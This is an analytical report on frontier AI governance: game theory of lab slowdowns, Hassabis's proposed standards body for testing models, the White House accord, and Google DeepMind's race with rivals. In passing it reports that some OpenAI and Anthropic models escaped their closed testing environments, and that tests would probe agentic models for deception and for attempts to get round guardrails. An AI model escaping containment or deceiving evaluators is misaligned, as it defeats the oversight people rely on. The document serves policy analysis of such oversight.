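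Google's position on a milder request is less clear. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Eventually 1,386 people signed it. Laura Weidinger, known for her work at DeepMind on the social risks of language models, was among those who added comments.

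Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as having endorsed the statement by the day after it appeared. Google was not on that list and has made no known endorsement since. A company that would pause if everyone else did should find the statement easy to support, because without the tools it calls for, nobody could tell whether everyone else had paused. But a day is a short time for a company of Google's size to approve anything, so its absence from that first list proves little.

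Google is not known to have paused any training either, though a lab can delay a training run without telling anyone. OpenAI said before Amodei's essay appeared that it had held back development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon 18 days after Hassabis's post. This broke no promise, since pacing in Amodei's sense allows a release once the safeguards are ready, but the endorsement had no visible effect on Google's pace.

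### When "we would if everyone did" is credible

Suppose Google and one rival must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Here are two versions of the choice, with numbers for how much Google values each outcome. The rival's values mirror Google's.

| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Google races alone | 4 | 3 |
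| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Google slows down alone | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the top two rows. Google would most like to race while its rival slows down in the first game, and for both to slow down in the second.

Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. In the first game, the prisoners' dilemma, slowing down is worth 3*q* to Google on average, and racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of *q*.

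In the second game, slowing down is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1. Slowing down is better if *q* is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, because each side wants to cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will too.

Google prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race in both games. A leader could therefore sincerely say "we would slow down if everyone did" in either game, but he would keep his word only in the second. In the first, once the rival has slowed down, Google gets 3 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it. The rival can predict this, so it has no reason to slow down. Hassabis's answer to Chang is therefore weak evidence about what Google would do, even if it was sincere.

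Which game the labs are playing depends on how much a lab would gain by racing alone. They are in the first game if a hurried AGI would probably be safe and make its owner enormously rich, and in the second if the winner would probably lose control of its own system. When *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine asked Hassabis what it would take to win, he said that winning "means helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely", according to the copy in Mint. Someone who really values the outcomes that way is in the second game, though Alphabet's shareholders may still be in the first.

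### What inspectors can change

In the second game, Google slows down if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it races. If inspectors raise that chance to 70%, slowing down is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so Google slows down even though its values haven't changed.

In the first game, racing is better at every value of *q*, so more confidence doesn't help. Inspectors have to make cheating less rewarding. Suppose they catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the honest side to start racing again, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is less than the 3 that Google gets from a joint slowdown if *d* is above one third. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the result is the same as in the second game, and slowing down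 is better whenever the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

The difficulty is catching a cheat early enough. If a self-improving loop turns a lead of a few weeks into one that nobody can close, three months is too late. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would be too slow on their own, but they also want evaluators to work continuously and have a clear way to raise the alarm.

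A slowdown is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose Google has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, and the arrangement fails if any of them races. The chance that all four slow down is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In the second game, Google would then race, even though each rival would probably have cooperated. Each rival would need to be about 84% likely to slow down before Google did too. A condition that covers "every other lab" is therefore much harder to satisfy than one that names two or three, though a shorter list leaves out companies that might race.

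### How much care a race leaves

Besides deciding whether to race or slow down, labs choose how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is unsafe, everyone gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

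Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader takes exactly that much care, or full care if Δ is at least as large as *e*. The probability of disaster depends on the lead and the enmity as follows:

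| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A leader has room to be careful if it is well ahead or if its rival wouldn't much mind losing. The worst case is two bitter rivals who are nearly level.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the care each one takes. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the same two teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Teams that discover they are close take very little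 care, and the extra care in races with a large lead doesn't make up for it.

This matters for what embedded evaluators publish. Reporting that Google has kept its safety promises would make it easier for a rival to slow down, but reporting that Google is three weeks ahead could lead the same rival to cut its testing. Evaluators should probably share information about whether a company has kept its promises much more freely than information about how far ahead it is.

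The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out agreements, inspectors and second chances, and assumes that a team that takes no care is certain to cause a disaster. The model's result about enmity is more useful. Halving *e* doubles the care that a team with a narrow lead can take, so an arrangement that gave the losers a good share of the benefits could reduce the danger without slowing anyone down. Hassabis and Amodei, who were cordial on stage at Davos, seem to have less enmity to overcome than their governments do.

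### What about China?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day Amodei's essay came out promoting this argument, according to Berkowitz. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

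A lead can last for years if the companies that hold it slow down only partly. Suppose that American labs are nine months ahead and slow down by a quarter, so that each year they make the progress that used to take them nine months. If Chinese labs keep advancing at the Americans' old rate, they gain three months a year and catch up in three years, about as long as Hassabis now expects AGI to take. If the American labs stopped completely, the Chinese labs would catch up in nine months. Chinese labs that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did, which would make the lead last longer.

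Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting chip sales to China, but he also wants China to cooperate in his third step, and Chinese leaders almost certainly see the tension. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has since taken a small step toward cooperation by agreeing with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful in an emergency, but neither side can use it to check how fast the other is going.

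None of this is an argument against a pause that includes China. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states would get ahead, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that covered everybody. Hassabis has gone further than Amodei by saying at Davos that he thought he would support such a pause.

### Would it be legal?

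Competitors who agree to hold back a better product act roughly like a cartel, and customers wait longer for the improvement. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies in April 2026 about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. US regulators have occasionally pursued companies merely for inviting rivals to collude, so even a public offer to slow down if others do carries some risk, which gives Hassabis a legitimate reason to be vague.

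Governments could remove the antitrust problem by exempting safety agreements or by setting the limits themselves, since companies that obey the same legal limit aren't colluding. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination in his second step would need this sort of government help.

Google could take his first step without anyone's permission and without speaking to a competitor, by letting in evaluators, publishing what they find and taking longer over its own testing. Antitrust law is a good explanation of why Google has not agreed with OpenAI to limit the speed of AI development, but it does not explain why Google has not matched OpenAI's pledge on evaluators.

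### Who would enforce it?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that their calls for a slowdown were an election-season "psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

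Amodei replies that companies should do what they can now while legislators write binding rules. He concedes in his second essay that nobody should rely on self-regulation by big technology companies alone. This is reasonable, but the rules have to be hard to evade. Mowshowitz agrees with most of Amodei's five principles but doubts that mandatory risk reports and tests would stop a company that wanted to get round them. He also thinks the labs have backed away from full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

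Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a more exact method, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove them true or false. Google's October finding that AI was not significantly speeding up its research from end to end would suit this method well. An embedded evaluator could compare how long Google's experiments took with and without the models' help, and publish the result.

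Apollo Research warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator who found that Gemini was doing most of the research on its successor would need some way to delay that research. Under Google's current framework, a governance body that Google has not named would still make that decision.

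## What is the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026?

On 14 July 2026, two months before he endorsed Amodei's essay, Hassabis published his own proposal for outside checks on the labs, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before companies release them. The plan is much more modest than a CERN for AGI, because the labs would keep building rival models and the body would only check them.

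He was worried about hacking and weapons, but he also wrote that people would need "robust safeguards to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". Whether the body could provide such safeguards depends largely on when it would get to see a model.

### From the benchmark to the market

A frontier model would go through these steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores a model must reach on them. A model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
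2. The body encourages frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, guard against hackers, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
3. The lab shares each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first it does so voluntarily.
4. The body and federal agencies test whether the model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats or other serious dangers. If the model can act as an agent, they also look for deception and for attempts to get round its safety guardrails.
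5. The lab works with the body to fix critical weaknesses that come to light after release.
6. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

Industry would pay most of the cost, which would be high because the body would need a lot of computing power and experts whom labs also want to hire. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. Labs would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

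The rules would cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

That exemption could later cover dangerous models. The body would update the benchmarks to keep up with AI, presumably by raising the threshold, so a model that counts as frontier in 2026 might be exempt in 2028 even though it would be just as good at helping someone make a weapon. A rising threshold makes sense for monitoring whoever is closest to AGI, but a fixed one would suit the weapons risk better. The body could use both, but Hassabis doesn't distinguish them.

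Thirty days is also the most notice a lab would have to give, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the US government was already pushing developers to submit models 30 days early. Hassabis added a permanent institution with its own funding and, eventually, the power to keep a model off the market.

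### What he told Axios

In June, the month before Hassabis made his proposal, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners until it had finished negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Even a lab that dislikes regulation might prefer a predictable 30-day test to a sudden government order.

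Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. He wanted winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, to sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

By then he had spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. He called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive" and said the other lab leaders agreed with the idea at a high level. This is his own account of private talks, and he had reason to sound hopeful. He gave few details, as in May, when he told Axios that he was discussing safety measures with rival labs but wouldn't say which.

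Starting with an American body made political sense. In February, Hassabis had asked for "smart regulation" at a summit in Delhi, where the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, firmly rejected global governance of AI, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). Hassabis's new plan did not require US officials to accept an international authority, and other countries could adopt the American standards later.

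It is much less clear why foreign companies would take part. ITPro points out that their only incentive is access to the US market, and that China had recently called for a global AI organisation open to every country. The incentive is weakest for a company that publishes its model's weights for free, because it may earn little from American customers and Americans can download the model anyway. A US sales ban would therefore do little about open-source models, yet Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

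### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation, funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA licenses brokers, inspects their firms, fines them when they break the rules and can bar people from the industry for life.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file its rules with the SEC, which can reject them, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may help enforce the law only if the government has final authority.

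Hassabis favors this arrangement because he wants neither pure industry self-regulation nor a traditional agency, which he thinks would be too slow and lack the right resources, as CzechCrunch's *Vytvořili jsme zázračný způsob, jak přimět myslet písek* reports. He has a point about resources, since a body with industry money could pay AI researchers far more than a civil service salary and buy computing power without waiting for Congress.

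FINRA's history suggests that the move from voluntary to compulsory testing could be slow. Its predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939, but Congress did not require most brokers to join such a body until 1983. Hassabis wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" the voluntary stage. It might, particularly after a serious accident, but a ban on untested models would probably need an act of Congress, so his timetable of a few months is realistic only for the voluntary stage.

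The proposed body would probably also have far fewer members than FINRA, which supervises about 3,000 firms and so can risk angering almost any one of them. There may be only about six frontier labs. If six labs shared the cost equally and one left during the voluntary stage, the body would lose a sixth of its income.

FINRA's inspectors can also demand a firm's records and question its staff whether or not the firm is about to sell anything new. Hassabis left this power out of his proposal, and his standards body would wait for a lab to bring it a model.

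### Following a model that stays inside the lab

A hypothetical lab uses a powerful model, Model A, only to help its own researchers design the next one. Each new generation takes 60 days, and the lab gives the body the full 30 days' notice before it sells anything.

| Day | What happens inside the lab | What the body receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers start using Model A to design Model B | Nothing |
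| 60 | They finish B and use it to design Model C | Nothing |
| 120 | They finish C and use it to design Model D | Nothing |
| 150 | They are halfway through D, and the lab prepares to sell C | Model C |
| 180 | They finish D, and C goes on sale | Nothing new |

The body never sees models A or B. It first sees C after C has already done half its work on D, and by the time customers can buy C, the lab has a better model. If the lab didn't sell any models, the body wouldn't receive any.

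Compulsory testing wouldn't change the table, because labs would have to pass the tests only to deploy a model in the US market. The definition of a frontier model depends on benchmark scores, not sales, so A would still meet it. If someone told the body that A existed, it could encourage the lab to protect A from theft and vet its users.

Eli Tyre, whom thezvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, noticed this problem and asked whether a company that used a frontier model only to develop more powerful AI would be exempt. As the essay is worded, the company would be exempt from testing. This is a serious gap in the plan, because Hassabis had just warned about recursively self-improving systems.

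Even when the body did receive a model, it might not test whether the model can speed up AI research. Hassabis lists no such test, though his phrase "other high-risk domains" leaves room for one. Google's own framework has thresholds for this ability and covers some high-risk internal uses, so Google had already promised more in writing on self-improvement than Hassabis was asking the industry to accept.

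Events that year also support Tyre. By October, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, as NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years* notes, and some of the models had escaped the closed environments where their developers were testing them. A check just before release comes too late to prevent such accidents.

There are still practical reasons to start with releases. Product launches are public, so the body would know if a lab had skipped the test. To find out about internal use, it would need inspectors with access to the lab, such as the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. Testing C could also reveal a flaw that it had picked up from A.

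The simplest fix would be to move the deadline, so that labs submit a frontier model and wait 30 days for the results before their researchers use it to design its successor. In the example, each generation would then take 90 days instead of 60, and the lab would produce about four a year instead of six. If the loop sped up until a generation took only ten days, the same wait would cut the number of generations a year from about 36 to nine. A fixed review period would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one, which is roughly what someone who fears a runaway loop should want.

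Labs would hate this change because they make many intermediate versions of a model and use them constantly. The body would need a sensible rule about which versions count, but the change fits easily into the rest of Hassabis's design.

### Would the labs control their own regulator?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, thought the proposal was better than nothing but that FINRA was a poor model for it. He saw a heightened risk of regulatory capture and did not think such a body could replace full government action. thezvi agreed, writing, "You need an SEC to your FINRA."

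Hassabis asked for federal oversight of the body but didn't name the agency that would provide it or say which of the body's decisions that agency could overrule. An agency that knew much less about AI than the people it oversaw would probably approve whatever they sent it.

"Capture" can mean that big companies use regulation to keep small rivals out, or that they persuade the regulator to go easy on them. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that the exemption for startups sidesteps the charge of capture. The exemption does address the complaint about small rivals, at least until one of them builds a frontier model, but it doesn't stop six large labs from influencing a body that they pay for, whose tests they help to write and whose staff may hope to work for them one day.

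A board with an independent majority would help, though much would depend on who appointed it. A fixed levy that labs had to pay whatever the results would also help. The experts' independence is harder to guarantee, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier lab, own shares in one or take research money from one.

### Too little, or more than anyone needs?

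Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" to see Hassabis setting out a framework for outside testing. He said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and develop standards from the results. His support was for the least controversial part of the plan. According to ITPro, Sam Altman had already made a similar call for a US-led framework, though that was not an endorsement of Hassabis's proposal. Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

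The harshest critics thought that inspecting models was an inadequate response to the emergency Hassabis had described. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, was glad that Hassabis admitted the race was extremely intense. But he was disappointed that the proposed body would judge whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are".

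Soares is partly right. Once the tests became compulsory, the proposal would bar any model that failed them from sale in the United States, but it has no plan for a dangerous model that the lab keeps, studies and uses.

He also complained that Hassabis wrote only that "experts disagree", without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Different estimates of the risk are probably the main reason people judge the plan so differently. If testing halved a 5% risk, the remaining 2.5% would still be frightening, but that would be a great improvement for the effort. Halving a 50% risk would leave 25%, and at those odds it would be sensible to stop development. Aaron Scher, who thinks developers must halt the creation of superintelligence, called the proposal "far too little too late".

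Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, wanted to prohibit superintelligence and objected to giving the industry any regulatory power. He has good reason to oppose the industry's money and influence, but much less reason to oppose the testing. A government that banned superintelligence would still need somebody to measure how capable the models were to know who was about to break the law.

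Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued from the other side that AI is like other software and that existing laws and incentives are enough. thezvi calls this the "stupid dissent", but the argument has some merit for ordinary harms. When a bad program loses a customer's money, the customer can sue, and the fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful. That deterrent doesn't work when the harm is too large for the company to pay for or when nobody can trace it to the model.

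Speaking to the *Guardian* in November, Geoffrey Hinton compared this approach with thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". He wanted companies to have to show an independent authority, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that their models do more good than harm. That standard is much tougher than Hassabis's, because a model could pass every test for known dangers and still not meet it.

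Armstrong's position had another weakness in July 2026. The government had just used existing law to freeze one company's models, so it could still intervene in AI companies even if the law did not change.

### The clause about slowing down

Hassabis wrote in his proposal that the body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Semafor described this as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than what he wrote. He didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need or whether a lab could refuse.

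Scher doubted that the body could start a slowdown, check that labs were obeying it or enforce it. Checking looks hardest, because staff who test finished models a month before launch can't tell how quickly a lab is training the next one. They would need to know what the lab's data centres were doing, and none of the six steps gives them that information.

One advantage of the FINRA model is that it might solve the antitrust problem. American courts have sometimes tolerated coordination under a regulator's supervision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. A standards body with a similar legal basis might be able to tell six labs to slow down without causing them to violate antitrust law.

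### From Dublin to "wrong regulation"

Hassabis, by then the lab's chair, returned to the subject at a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He called recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots" from systems that were not yet very powerful, and said major incidents could follow in the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure such systems. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) adds that he thought the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body. He wanted a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly as the technology did.

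NDTV reports that he also wanted developers to test new models first in "sandboxes", environments with no connection to the outside world. According to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, he wanted cybersecurity defenders to get new models before the public, so that they could fix software weaknesses before attackers found them. The sandboxes would partly address the gap in his July plan, because developers would have to use them well before the 30-day review.

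Others in Dublin spoke more bluntly about the law. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said companies were not putting enough time and resources into testing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new AI safety laws and said the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation. Hassabis asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

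A week later, *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine published the interview that contained his latest AGI forecast. The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin. The Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives a longer version, in which he says that regulating something people don't yet fully understand will almost certainly produce the wrong rules. Both outlets reported the interview secondhand, so the meaning of the remark is more certain than its exact wording.

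Much of the apparent conflict goes away if he was objecting to detailed laws that are slow to change. He had told an audience at Stanford that regulation should be "fleet-footed" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), and he designed his July body to replace outdated tests every few months. A bad test could therefore be removed much sooner than a bad law, which may last for decades. He had also proposed starting with voluntary testing so that people could learn what works before making it compulsory.

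The longer version is harder to reconcile with the July essay, in which Hassabis gave people's poor understanding of AI as a reason to build an institution immediately. In October he gave it as a reason to hold back from regulating. Taken literally, the October argument would also rule out his own sixth step, compulsory testing, until people understood the technology properly. If AGI is two to three years away and, as he says, research is ahead of understanding, that may not happen before AGI arrives.

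His comparison also leaves out how easily people could correct each mistake. An unnecessary test might delay a safe model by a month, but if a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, nobody can get them back. Wrong regulation can be worse than none, such as when it drives developers to countries with no rules or convinces everyone that an untested danger is under control. But as a general rule, the remark gives too much support to people who want no regulation at all, a position Hassabis doesn't hold.

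### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between the July essay and the Dublin speech, Google signed the voluntary White House accord, which is much weaker than the scheme Hassabis wanted. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit nobody can enforce it in court.

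The accord is more like the auditing of company accounts than like FINRA. Under Hassabis's plan, one body would give every frontier lab the same tests. An auditor that works for one company depends on that company for its fee, and without common tests, it would be hard to compare a good report on Google with a good report on OpenAI. The accord also has no equivalent of the plan's final step, which would keep a model that fails off the market.

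It could improve on his plan in one respect, because auditors who examine a company's internal controls might look at how its researchers use unreleased models. A body that tested only products would miss that. Whether the auditors do this depends on what the company agrees to show them.

Hassabis hoped his standards body would be operating by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of it. In November Hinton was still asking for an independent authority, and TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* described Trump as favouring companies that regulate themselves. Some pre-release testing takes place in the United States. OpenAI, for example, negotiated an arrangement with the Commerce Department for GPT-5.6 under the threat of an export order, but it covered only that model and involved no independent board.

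## How hard has Google competed while its leaders warned?

When Hassabis proposed his standards body in July 2026, he was running a lab that Google had put together three years earlier to help it catch up. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google earned most of its money from search, and people could now ask a chatbot instead. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, writes that the company declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business.

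### From Bard to the merger

Google already had chatbots in its laboratories but had not released them widely, partly because they made things up. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai announced a rival called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

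In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that a manager had overruled her own team's assessment that Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI was still a top priority. It had labelled Bard an experiment, and it used the same label two years later in a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind can't be blamed for Bard, because other parts of Google built it.

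Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. Google said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Forty days later, Hassabis signed the statement on the risk of extinction.

The merger changed what DeepMind worked on. The lab gave up some projects that seemed too academic or had no clear path to a consumer product, a former employee told Langley (2024) for *How Google CEO Sundar Pichai Shook Up His Leadership Team*. Hassabis called the combined lab the "engine room" of Google.

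Pichai continued to reorganise, usually to gain speed. In April 2024 he moved more of the teams that build models into the lab, as part of changes that Google's *Building for our AI future* says were meant to "improve velocity and execution". That October he gave Hassabis the team behind the Gemini app, a move that Google's *The AI opportunity* says would "enable fast deployment of our new models". When he made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, he promised "faster iteration" in a memo, according to Semafor.

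By the end of 2024, Hassabis was in charge of the research, the models and the app through which the public used them. Langley reports that he had also taken over the Responsible AI group. Having one person in charge of both safety and launches can get safety staff involved early, but it also means that the executive who hears their objections has a launch date to meet.

### The releases

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023. These are the main releases since, dated from when anyone outside Google could first use each model, even in a limited preview:

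| Model | First available | Time since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 10 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 3½ months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 3 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 4 weeks |

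The average gap is five months. Google also released many smaller models in between, including three on one day in July 2026, as Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reports.

The gaps between releases don't shrink steadily, though one might expect them to if each Gemini model were greatly speeding up work on the next. But release dates are a poor measure of the pace of research. Google released Carbon four weeks after Argon and probably developed the two side by side. A long gap can also hide a model that went wrong, as happened in the summer of 2026.

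### Three weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index. No single test works for every model, because the old ones become too easy and the new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch therefore estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is

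1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

On this index, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each held the record for about three weeks. OpenAI released its o3 model 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

The best score on Epoch's index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so three weeks of progress adds less than one point. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 were about eight points apart. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, rivals who know they are this close take very little care over safety.

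Google also made its rivals hurry. According to Nolan, Gemini 3 did so well that OpenAI declared a code red in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT had led Google to declare one. A lead that makes rivals work harder may not last long enough for the leader to use it for safety work.

The index measures models' ability on tests, but companies also compete in other ways. Pichai claimed more than 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in August 2026, when Google's models had fallen well behind. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI overall without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud business and the products. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their models, which suggests that slowing down would hurt Google's business less than theirs.

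### "The final race to AGI"

In December 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the stakes were high and that they needed to "move faster as a company". He wanted the Gemini app to "close the gap and establish a leadership position", according to Fortune (2024).

Two months later Sergey Brin sent a memo to Google's Gemini staff. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* quotes him as writing that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google could win it but had to "turbocharge our efforts". He recommended 60 hours a week as the most productive amount of work and wanted people in the office at least every weekday. He complained that nobody could wait 20 minutes to run a bit of code.

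Brin also wanted the people building Gemini to stop "building nanny products", because he thought Google's AI was overrun with filters. Such filters mostly make a chatbot refuse awkward questions, and removing a silly one does nothing to bring on runaway self-improvement. Still, Brin was telling the team to hurry and trust users more. That same month in Paris, Hassabis warned about the race, which Brin wanted Google to win.

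The long hours continued. In the summer of 2026, one DeepMind engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". The engineer said people were pushing themselves so hard "because it is a race", and that constant crunch time burns people out. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had spoken publicly of their excitement. Tired people make mistakes, so the long hours are probably bad for safety as well as morale, though nobody has shown that they caused a particular failure.

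Brin stepped up the pressure in 2026. In April, just after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, he addressed hundreds of employees and urged the lab to move faster, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. One source told Reuters that Brin had also used his influence as co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement.

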